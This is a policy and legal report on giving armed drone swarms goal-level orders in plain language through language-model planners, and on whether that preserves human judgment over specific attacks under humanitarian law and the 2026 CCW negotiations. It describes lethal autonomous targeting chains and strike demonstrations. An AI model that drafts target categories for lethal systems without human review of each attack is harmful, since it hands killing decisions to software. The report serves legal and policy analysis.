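# Goal-level conversational tasking of weapons and the requirement of human judgment over specific attacks

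## How an order given in words becomes a strike

Goal-level tasking means telling a system what to achieve and within what limits, and leaving it to choose the targets and the steps. Armed forces have long given people orders of this kind. Companies in the United States and Europe are now building software that accepts such orders in ordinary spoken or written language, works out a plan, and sends it to a group of drones or ground vehicles. If those vehicles carry explosives and, once activated, can select and strike targets without further human intervention, they form an autonomous weapon system.

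The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, and many states hold that a human must judge each specific attack, not just the mission as a whole. An operator who states a goal may never see the individual targets. Whether that operator has made the judgment the ICRC calls for depends partly on law and partly on who or what decided each detail between the order and the strike.

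In an invented case, an operator (the person who gives the instruction and activates the system) has a group of armed drones near a river and tells it, "Stop armoured vehicles crossing the two bridges before dawn; stay inside the marked area; keep away from the village." The drones carry eight munitions in total, the marked area covers 12 square kilometres, and the mission lasts six hours.

### From the sentence to the release

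The operator has already decided the purpose, the kind of object, two places, a deadline, an outer boundary and an exclusion, and software has not yet filled in anything. Soldiers call this form of order commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end that lets subordinates act without detailed instructions. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute, proposed giving drones a version of it so that they could carry on when jamming cuts the radio link. He thought the "key tasks" within the intent, the discrete things a force must do, would be the easiest part to convert into machine inputs.

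Still, the operator at the river hasn't said whose armoured vehicles are meant, or whether "crossing" includes a tank idling 300 metres short of the bridge. Nor has the operator said how far "away" from a village is, or whether that limit applies to flying or only to striking. Wrecking the bridges would also stop the vehicles, and the operator has neither ordered that nor ruled it out. A human lieutenant would settle most of these points from training and common sense, and ask about the rest.

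In the systems now under development, a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, then turns the words into a structured plan. The clearest public account comes from an unarmed search system. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan connected OpenAI's GPT-4o model to three drones named Red, Yellow and Blue. They gave the model a list of functions the drones could perform, rules for mapping words onto those functions, worked examples, and an instruction to answer only in JSON, a rigid text format that other programs can read. When given an order such as "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model returns two function calls, one to send Yellow back to its launch point and one to hand waypoints 25 to 28 to Blue.

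That order needs almost no interpretation, but in the bridge order the village has to be converted into a polygon with a margin around it, dawn into a clock time, and "armoured vehicles" into a list of classes that the sensors can recognise. If the operator gave no margin, it comes from a default setting, an engineer's rule or the model's guess. *Team Players*, David Strachan's 2026 article on voice control of naval drones, warned that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing could change what the machines do.

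Designers have ways to reduce this problem. Ludwig and colleagues let their model return a request for clarification instead of commands. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes software that assembles every task from predefined blocks and shows the operator how it has interpreted the order. Fury, software from the Californian start-up Scout AI (2026), submits the finished plan to the commander for approval. All of these let a person correct a number before anything flies, but a tired operator may not notice that the margin around the village is 50 metres instead of 500.

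Next the software divides the plan among the vehicles. In the three-drone system, a supervising agent read the mission file, split the waypoints among the drones, and reassigned them when a drone reported a low battery or the operator recalled one. Ludwig and colleagues tested this in four live flights. Two worked from start to finish, except that one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind and had to be recalled manually. In the other two, the supervising agent did not take over from the human pilots, reporting that safety conditions were unmet, and the operator, under pressure, kept repeating the command. The researchers suspected a discrepancy in the altitude data.

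Other designs have no supervisor. BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) describes drones that each make decisions locally and reorganise when one drops out. In either kind of design, the operator at the river doesn't decide which drone flies where, and would rarely want to. But these assignments affect more than efficiency, because the system's view of whatever drives onto the eastern bridge depends on which drone is watching, from what height and with which camera.

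The system then compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, the general description (such as a shape or radar signature) that an object must match before the system may strike it. In Corbett's scenario for the Modern War Institute, planners list valuable enemy systems and mark the areas where they expect to find them. The drones fly to those areas and run object detection on the incoming video. When the software assigns an object a class name that is on the list, it estimates the object's coordinates. In the bridge case, the operator chose a category, and engineers had decided months earlier, through their training images and confidence thresholds, what would count as a member of it. The software then classifies a warm shape on the approach road at half past three in the morning as a member of that category, before any human has thought about it.

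What happens after a match depends on the design. Corbett's drone flies back towards its operator until the radio link returns, then sends the coordinates for other units to act on. Another drone might send a picture and wait for approval. A drone built to strike on its own would release its weapon or dive at the target. The last human act would then be activation, the moment after which the system needs no further human action to select and strike. A strike is one application of force to a person or object, or to several at once. At the river, activation might come at ten in the evening, five and a half hours before the first strike.

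The plan may also change after an operator approves it, so drones in the air hours later may be following a different one. Scout AI advertises that Fury adjusts its plan as the situation develops. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software to command mixed groups of drones by voice or text. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes official guidance that the software must work even when the link to the operator comes and goes. The software must also give operators a realistic picture of the link and of what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

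### Speech, goals and the missing second look

Publicity for these products tends to conflate giving orders in ordinary language, specifying goals instead of targets, and having no human decide later on each target. A system can easily have one of these features without the others.

Strachan opens with a fictional scene that separates the first from the other two. Sensors detect an intruder near a seabed cable, and a watch officer orders three underwater drones, aloud, to investigate the contact, labelled XRAY. They send back an image, and software matches it to a Chinese underwater drone with 98 per cent confidence. The officer, who has also recognised the silhouette, orders a strike on XRAY and reads out a personal authorisation code. The officer speaks to the machines in something close to plain English throughout, but still looks at one object and decides to destroy it, and giving the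 order by voice does not weaken that judgment. Conversely, an operator could draw the 12 square kilometres on a map, tick "armoured vehicle" in a menu and press a launch button without speaking, and this would raise every difficulty that the spoken bridge order raises.

Both the content of the order and what happens after it matter. An operator may name a particular truck, a category such as armoured vehicles, or only an aim, such as keeping the far bank clear. Even an order that states only an aim causes little trouble if the software submits each candidate target for a human decision. The question about human judgment becomes acute when the operator has supplied only a goal and nobody reviews the target before the weapon strikes. Conversational tasking, which means giving orders in everyday language over one or several exchanges, is relevant mainly because it makes such orders so easy to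 give. Unlike a pilot with a joystick, an operator who gives an order this way does not have to watch the target.

Official phrases don't reliably show which kind of system is on offer. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March on a Pentagon solicitation for drone swarms with automatic target recognition, in which officials asked for both "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm and "meaningful human command" over it. Scout AI describes a human "in the loop for supervision", although many people use "in the loop" for systems that fire only after a human agrees. The wording doesn't specify what the operator sees or when.

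### What companies and armed forces have shown

Of these products, Anura, from the American firm Primordial Labs, has the clearest record of military adoption and the most modest function: it lets a soldier fly small drones by talking into a headset. Military Times (2025) reported in March 2025 that the company was supplying at least 8,000 licences that year to the Army's "transformation in contact" units, the brigades and divisions that try out new equipment in the field. According to Janes, soldiers in the 10th Mountain and 3rd Infantry Divisions were to test it on three types of small drone. heise online's *Primeordial Labs controls military drones with natural language* describes a demonstration in Virginia where operators told reconnaissance drones to climb to a given height, fly to a point, and manoeuvre so as to observe something. The firm's chief executive, Lee Ritholtz, said that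 the software runs entirely on local hardware and needs no large language model. The operators ordered only manoeuvres, so there was no strike to approve. The Army's order is good evidence that it wants voice control, but no evidence that it wants to hand over the choice of targets.

Scout AI went further in a demonstration of its Fury Orchestrator, filmed in central California and publicised on 18 February 2026. The software received an order to find and destroy a truck standing 500 metres east of an airfield. An off-road vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched drones, which flew towards the truck. One received what TechSpot calls "computational clearance" to detonate its charge on impact, and the sequence ran without real-time human intervention. NextGen Defense, working from the company's footage, adds that another drone kept watch and generated a report afterwards. It also mentions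 several ground vehicles, while Scout AI mentions only one.

The operator in that test named a single target. The company says the commander also approved the plan beforehand, and TechSpot reports that nobody approved the strike as it happened. The footage shows a team of drones destroying a vehicle, but it is the company's claim that no one scripted the run and that Fury redirected the drones and sequenced their actions by itself. The test demanded little of target recognition, since an unarmed truck at a known spot on a test site is about as easy as targets get. The sample order in New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, "find the red vehicle", also names one object that the commander already has in mind. The company intends Fury to do more. OODA Loop, summarising a TechCrunch visit in April 2026, described it as a model to operate military equipment, first for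 logistics and soon for autonomous weapons.

A Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge shows how easily viewers can misread such footage. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one drone led three explosive drones, which hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said, "The leader drone will identify what needs to be hit," which suggests that the machine chose the tanks. But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion's account is right, a person chose all three tanks, and the software handled only the approach and the timing.

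Goal-level orders entered official American plans with the prize contest. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology companies, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In the launch notice, DIU (2026) quotes that group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, as wanting "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The bridge order fits that description. Such orders go well beyond the Navy's earlier swarm trials, which Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes as about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and a choreographed display by a second system.

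The sample orders that officials published are milder than Donovan's phrase. One is to put five craft into formation, and another is for the group to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a line. A further example, which Strachan cites, is to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres while avoiding radar. None of these is an order to strike. The contest does move towards strikes in its later phases, which, according to ThePrint, include "target-related awareness and sharing" and end with "launch to termination". Officials have not said publicly whether a person must approve each target in those phases.

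Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, with no part in weapons integration or targeting authority. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted a similar limit on generative AI in general. It also reports that SpaceX and xAI were working together on the whole project.

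The limit works as a safeguard for an order like "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", where translation is close to mechanical. It protects much less for the bridge order, where translating means drawing the polygon around the village and deciding which classes of object count as armoured. Those choices largely determine what the drones will hit, regardless of who formally holds the targeting authority.

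The contest was to last six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed the department's statement that the results were not yet public and would be released only on completion. In Europe, BAE Systems advertised a controller in May 2026 that lets an operator give a drone swarm an objective, in speech or writing, and leaves the swarm to determine how to achieve it. The company claims to have demonstrated coordinated behaviour across several air and ground systems, but it describes no strike and concedes that drone swarms are a long way from deployment.

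None of these demonstrations completed the whole chain. In the two that ended in an explosion, a human had apparently picked out the targets beforehand. Where operators gave broader orders, either the drones carried no weapons or the makers describe no strike. But the separate parts exist. Corbett noted in the Modern War Institute article that Ukraine had already fielded an armed drone with onboard object detection, though its full capability was unknown. Adding a language interface and a planner to such a drone looks more like an engineering task than a research problem, and the Pentagon has offered $100 million for much of that work.

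### The attacker's duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on whoever carries out an attack. The main text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as binding custom.

Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. A tank on its way to the bridge is a lawful target, but an armoured ambulance that may fit the same target profile is not, and neither is a tank crew that has climbed out to surrender.

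The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule can therefore allow an attack on a tank alone on the bridge but forbid an attack on the same tank with a bus behind it. Anyone applying the rule needs to know roughly how much military advantage destroying the tank would bring at that moment and who is near it.

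Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians as far as feasible. They include choosing means and methods that reduce the harm, giving warning where circumstances allow, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Cancelling or suspending an attack is difficult for an operator whose drones are out of radio contact.

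Verification is one of the required precautions, and the duty that goal-level tasking strains most. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Lawyers dispute whether "attack" here means each strike or can mean a whole mission. If it means each strike, the operator at the river may owe up to eight verifications, but if it can mean the mission, perhaps only a single, more general check.

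All of these duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they fight for. American policy similarly requires designers to build such systems so that operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Modern War Institute article. Software can carry out a step that a duty requires, as a rangefinder measures distance, but the duty stays with the person who relies on it. If one of the eight munitions hits an ambulance, a court may try the operator or the commander, but not the language model, for failing to verify the target, and another state may demand reparation from their state.

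## What the law and the draft rules ask of the human

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Several people at the river could fit that description. A commander wanted the bridges closed, a staff officer may have drawn the 12-square-kilometre area, and the operator spoke the order and activated the drones. The article does not require one person to make all the judgments, and it does not specify how close to the explosion they must be made.

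The Protocol is more definite about what these people must judge. They must verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural, and weigh the civilian harm from the attack, whatever its size. The Protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" doesn't set a size either.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on what "becomes apparent", and the drafters did not say to whom. If a drone's camera records a red cross on the side of a vehicle while nobody is watching the video, a lawyer could argue either way about whether anything has become apparent.

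Article 57 binds every state that has ratified the Protocol. Türkiye and the United States have not ratified it, so Article 57's duties bind them only where customary law imposes the same duties. None of the newer texts on autonomous weapons has comparable legal force, though several are more specific about the human's role.

### The ICRC's phrase and the principles of 2019

The phrase "a specific attack" comes from a recommendation for new law in the position that the ICRC published on 12 May 2021. ICRC (2021) urged states to adopt binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would regulate all other autonomous weapons, with limits on how long, how widely and on what scale a force may use them, partly to enable "human judgement and control in relation to a specific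 attack".

The phrase therefore gives the purpose of the limits. The recommendation sets no number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, and it does not require a person to approve each target. The same document describes autonomous weapons as ones whose user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", and the ICRC would still permit some of them. It evidently thought that a person could sometimes judge a specific attack without having picked the specific target. The recommendation leaves it to the states that would negotiate the rules to decide how small an attack must be for that to be possible.

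The river order would meet some of the ICRC's other proposed limits but might not meet others. Tanks are military objectives by nature, the type of target the ICRC suggested allowing. But it also suggested limiting these weapons to situations such as those where no civilians are present, and requiring effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. There is a village near the river, and jamming may cut the radio link. In 2021 the ICRC found that most existing autonomous weapons worked in autonomous mode only briefly, that many were fixed in place, and that a human supervised almost all of them in real time. Operating for six hours over 12 square kilometres, possibly out of contact, would differ considerably from that practice.

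States themselves had agreed on something much vaguer two years earlier, when the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) highlights their agreement that "human responsibility" for decisions on using weapon systems and force "must be retained". The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than judgment, since an operator can be fully responsible for a strike without having considered the target.

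### Which systems the 2026 report covers

The CCW is a framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which could become the basis for a new protocol or for something weaker. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had maintained a rolling text since 2024. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two versions of the rolling text and two drafts of the report among the documents that preceded the final report.

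Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that are jointly "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

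The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The Chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording left the station out. Under the new wording, components may count merely because they can contribute to choosing and engaging a target.

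In the river case, the language model that draws the polygon around the village helps determine what the drones may hit. If the model counts as part of the combination, a state may have to examine it in the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons. Sari raises the same possibility for sensors and analytical software in a network, but thinks it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

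On the afternoon of 4 September, before the adoption, the Chair recorded how the group had understood the paragraph. According to the transcript published by the United Nations, which was produced by speech recognition and is not an official record, the Chair said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. The purpose a company designed a system for, or its primary function, is irrelevant, and the group had considered and declined proposals framed in those terms. A manufacturer therefore couldn't exclude a drone that finds its own targets from the characterization by describing it as a reconnaissance tool with an optional warhead.

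### A formation or a category

The Chair then turned to the expression "specific group of targets", which appears in the second sentence of a sub-paragraph of paragraph 25. Under the first sentence, a system remains within the characterization when a human has set only potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence concerns targets that people have themselves determined. The December draft had a simpler version of the first sentence, under which an operator who sets target parameters does not thereby take the system out of the characterization, but it had no counterpart to the second.

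The Chair understands a specific group as one that the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". But if the operator supplies only a category or class, and the system itself works out which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the system still falls within the characterization.

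In the order at the river, the operator specified a category, "armoured vehicles", and nobody had identified any particular ones. The marked area, the two bridges and the deadline narrow that category a great deal, and on a quiet night it might contain only five tanks. Even so, the drones, not the operator, would find and select those five.

Suppose instead that a reconnaissance drone finds the five tanks at nine in the evening, parked under trees east of the river. The operator looks at the picture and orders the drones to destroy those tanks if they move towards the bridges. In this case a person has identified a formation, even if the operator never learns which drone hit which tank. A person also identified the truck in Scout AI's demonstration and, apparently, the three tanks at Camp Blanding.

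Real operations will produce cases in between that the Chair's example doesn't settle. Two more vehicles may join the column after dark, or the drones may lose the five tanks behind a ridge and later find five similar ones by matching them to a target profile. The Chair also didn't say what happens when the same drones can do both jobs. If only capability matters, they might stay within the characterization even when the operator has named a formation, and the exclusion would then exclude little. He asked only that delegations read the two sentences together and consistently.

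There was also a dispute about timing. In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement" to the conditions for exclusion. It argued that the essential question was who determines the target, and that once the personnel had done so, a human had "already" made the critical targeting judgment. In the understanding he recorded on 4 September, the Chair likewise referred to who determined the targets but not to when the strike must follow.

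After reading out the understanding, he invited comments. Türkiye spoke about other paragraphs, nobody else asked to speak, and he suspended the meeting. So no state contested the distinction in that session. That gives it some weight as a guide to what the negotiators meant, though silence late on the last day is weak evidence of agreement. If a weapon comes within paragraph 25, the report's provisions on lethal autonomous weapons apply to it, including those on the human role, but that does not make the weapon unlawful.

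### Control and human judgment in paragraph 36

In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the requirement was for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Five measures followed:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements
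- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify without human intervention
- a means of deactivating the weapon in time, or of making it destroy or neutralise itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

The river order, which specifies armoured vehicles, six hours, 12 square kilometres and eight munitions, resembles the second of these measures almost item by item. The draft did not mention a human judging each target. It called for human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions", which a lawyer could read as an assessment before activation or one that continues during the mission.

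On 3 September, in the final week, the Chair circulated a revised draft. He explained his changes at a meeting that day, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had split one measure so that its central point stood alone, and had replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. He asked delegations to hold their comments on the paragraphs about the human role until an informal meeting that evening, because many of them regarded those paragraphs as a package.

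A week later, the Chair presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee of the Review Conference. According to the transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. His summary ties the requirement to lawful use of the weapon and does not mention a specific attack or target.

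The reversal of the two nouns was one of the most sharply disputed points of the session. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), traces the distinction behind the dispute to a proposal that Pakistan made in September 2025. Pakistan uses "human judgment" to mean deciding whether a target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It uses "human control" to mean the power to act on those judgments by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

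Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep "human" in front of both "control" and "judgment". They worried that the wording "control and human judgment" could allow a machine to exercise control with no human involved. Human Rights Watch (2026) made the same recommendation in its statement of 4 September. On Pakistan's terms, the river operator exercises control by setting a boundary and a deadline. An operator can exercise a lot of control in this way without ever judging whether a given vehicle is a lawful target.

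The adopted paragraph lists measures (a) to (d), and accounts of (d) conflict. Türkiye, in its statement to the United Nations meeting on the afternoon of 4 September, treated 36(d) as a provision on changes to a mission and said for the record that it allows autonomous functions within parameters a human has authorised beforehand. The same day, Human Rights Watch urged delegations to retain an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, along with the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. But 한겨레21, which compared the version published on 14 September with the June draft, lists the clause on mission parameters among those the negotiators removed.

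This could be because the clause was cut in the last hours of the group's work, after Türkiye spoke, or because it was reworded and the magazine counted that as a deletion. The difference matters in the river example because a clause of this kind would determine whether a planner such as Fury may add a third bridge on its own.

### What the negotiators took out

Several other provisions were removed, and 한겨레21 gives the fullest account. The most important for goal-level tasking prohibited using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, in the words of the December draft. The ICRC (2026) had singled out paragraph 32 of the July draft, which contained this prohibition, as one to protect. Israel argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not require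 foreseeing the weapon's own effects for its use to be lawful. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already confined these weapons to lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

The argument matters for the operator at the river. At ten in the evening, the operator can anticipate that something near the bridges will explode, probably an armoured vehicle, but not which vehicle it will be or what will be beside it. If the clause had survived, lawyers would have had to decide how much of this a person must foresee. The underlying duties remain in general law, so the deletion leaves the question to Article 57 and the other existing rules.

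The draft also no longer includes the item on limiting the number of engagements a system may carry out autonomously, or the provision that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their systems work. Russia, India and Israel had said that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day, describing traceability, for instance, as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Türkiye had objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

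The report keeps a weaker version of this provision. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report's risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". He had explained on 3 September that such understanding is hard to ensure.

The Chair removed a ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would dilute existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Austria later told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the progress states had made, but is a sufficient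 basis for negotiations.

Even without the deletions, the report would not bind anyone. France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty. Türkiye stated for the record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report reflects only obligations a state already has, and that references to control and human judgment create no new standard. States can still cite the report as evidence of what they all accepted in 2026, and the next round of talks can build on it.

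### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide on further work. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate because the conference decides by consensus. The 128 member states instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework once the drafting is complete.

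The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory committee in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. On that view, an international text could endorse human control without specifying what the river operator has to see.

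Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss president of the conference, Ambassador Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The group may recommend either form at the end, and any state can still withhold its consent to the result.

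### The Pentagon's directive and a German reading

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in its current form on 25 January 2023. The phrase refers to the use of force in general and does not specify whether the judgment concerns a mission, an attack or a single target. The word "appropriate" lets the required amount of judgment vary with the weapon and the setting. The United States argues that a person can exercise such judgment through limits set before activation, but its critics disagree.

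The directive does make clear that people must exercise the judgment. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that the directive defines an operator as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system". A language model that turns the spoken order into a plan can't be the operator under this definition, however much of the detail it supplies.

The 2023 wording appears to have remained in force until at least mid-2026. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still calling for the definitions to be updated on 24 July, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive is department policy and binds the officials and forces under the department. The department can rewrite it without asking other states, and it gives foreign victims no treaty rights.

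The German parliament's research service gave an outside reading of the existing law on 6 November 2026, after a member asked when a human's part in the decision to deploy a weapon amounts to effective and legally sufficient control over the concrete application of force. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) starts from the position that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate international law. A state that uses them has the same duties as with any other weapon. No treaty deals specifically with them, and they have no binding definition.

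The study then distinguishes the weighing that attackers can do before they use force from the decisions that someone has to make in the concrete situation. Letting a machine make the latter raises legal and ethical concerns, especially where the legal assessment is complex. The study also reports the opposing argument that autonomous systems may be more precise, faster and less prone to human error.

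At the river, the operator can judge at ten in the evening what stopping a tank before dawn would be worth, but can't yet weigh the danger to a bus that pulls up behind the tank at half past three. The study discusses lost radio links and swarms as special cases, and the river order involves both. The possible criteria it considers for effective control are what people know about the system, how predictable it is, whether they can supervise it and intervene, and whether someone can be held responsible. The study gives its authors' expert opinion, not parliament's view, and is not binding on German forces or anyone else.

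| Text | Object of human judgment or duty | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57, First Additional Protocol (1977) | "An attack" and "the objectives to be attacked" | Yes, for states that have ratified; others only through custom |
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Responsibility for decisions on using weapon systems and force | No |
| ICRC position (2021) | "A specific attack" | No, it recommends new rules |
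| Experts' report (2026) | Lawful use of the weapon, in the Chair's summary | No |
| CCW instrument planned for 2027–2028 | Undecided | Undecided |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "The use of force" | Only within the US Department of Defense |
| Bundestag study (2026) | The concrete application of force | No, it is an expert opinion |

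## The case that stating a goal is not judging an attack

On the strict view, when an operator tells drones to "stop armoured vehicles crossing the two bridges", nobody has yet judged an attack. A judgment in the legal sense concerns what a weapon will hit and who will be nearby at the time, and the operator may know very little about either when giving the instruction. The ICRC holds a careful version of this view. Some states hold something close to it, and the groups campaigning against "killer robots" go further than either.

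The fullest argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the organisation published in October 2025 and revised that December. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. An attacker can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions only by judging the circumstances of the case. No formula can fully capture whether a truck is a military objective or whether civilian harm would be excessive.
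2. Humans must make those judgments and answer for them. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to decide whether its work is good enough for the attack to be lawful.
3. After activation, no human chooses the target or the time and place of the strike. The weapon strikes when something its sensors pick up matches the target profile.
4. The user must therefore assess, before activating the weapon, whether every strike it could make would be lawful. The assessment has to cover whatever might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any point in the mission, and allow for changes that a person could reasonably foresee.
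5. Nobody can make that assessment unless strict limits on targets, area, duration, number of strikes and surroundings keep the possible outcomes few.

So a user who activates an autonomous weapon without such limits hasn't made the judgment the law requires, even if the mission's purpose is clear.

Step 3 is close to a definition. Israel disputes step 2, and told the Group of Governmental Experts that humanitarian law does not require human determination. But the argument depends mostly on step 4. A gunner who can see a tank has one strike to assess, while someone who launches a drone that will find its own tank has to assess a whole range of possible strikes, most of which will never happen. A person who delegates the choice of target therefore has more to think through beforehand.

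The fair reading of step 4 is that the user must think through everything likely enough to matter. Taken literally, the step would rule out every weapon, since any shell can fall short. The ICRC does write of "any and all possible strikes", but also of reasonably foreseeable changes and of predicting a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty.

For the river order, that means asking what might match "armoured vehicle" before dawn, including the ambulance, the surrendering crew and the tank with a bus behind it. If the villagers left last week and the army has closed the road, nearly every kind of unlawful strike is very unlikely, and the operator can honestly conclude that the strikes will be lawful. The operator can't honestly conclude that if people still live in the village and drive over the eastern bridge to reach a clinic. The order is worded identically in both cases,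 so the conclusion depends on what the operator knows about the place.

At the experts' last session, according to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's representative agreed with several states that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. It requires humans to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", so the ICRC is not asking for someone to look at each tank. The ICRC also counts each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, though lawyers disagree on this point.

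### Who set the parameters?

All of this assumes that the user knows what the weapon is searching for. The ICRC describes target profiles as "pre-programmed", which is true of the weapons it had in mind. A crew launching a drone against enemy radars, for example, can look up which signals will trigger it.

Suppose the operator at the river had said instead, "Keep the enemy from using the east bank before dawn." A language model then determines what counts as using the bank. It might list tanks and military trucks, then a fuel tanker, an excavator widening the ramp, and people carrying crates. The engineers trained the drones' software to recognise excavators, but they never decided that excavators were targets. The operator decided that the enemy shouldn't use the bank, but never thought about excavators. If a drone destroys one, it is hard to name the person who chose that kind of target.

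On the ICRC's argument, this is worse than ordinary uncertainty about what will drive past, because the user must also understand how the target profile is defined. In a closely similar case, the ICRC says that someone who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and which ones, is carrying out an indiscriminate attack. By that standard, the east-bank order would be unlawful even if the drones happened to hit only tanks.

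The ICRC didn't write this paper with language models in mind, and it excluded software that only assists human decisions. Extending the argument to a planner that drafts target types before activation is an inference. It seems a safe one, because step 4 depends on what the user knows, which is the same whether an engineer or a model wrote the list.

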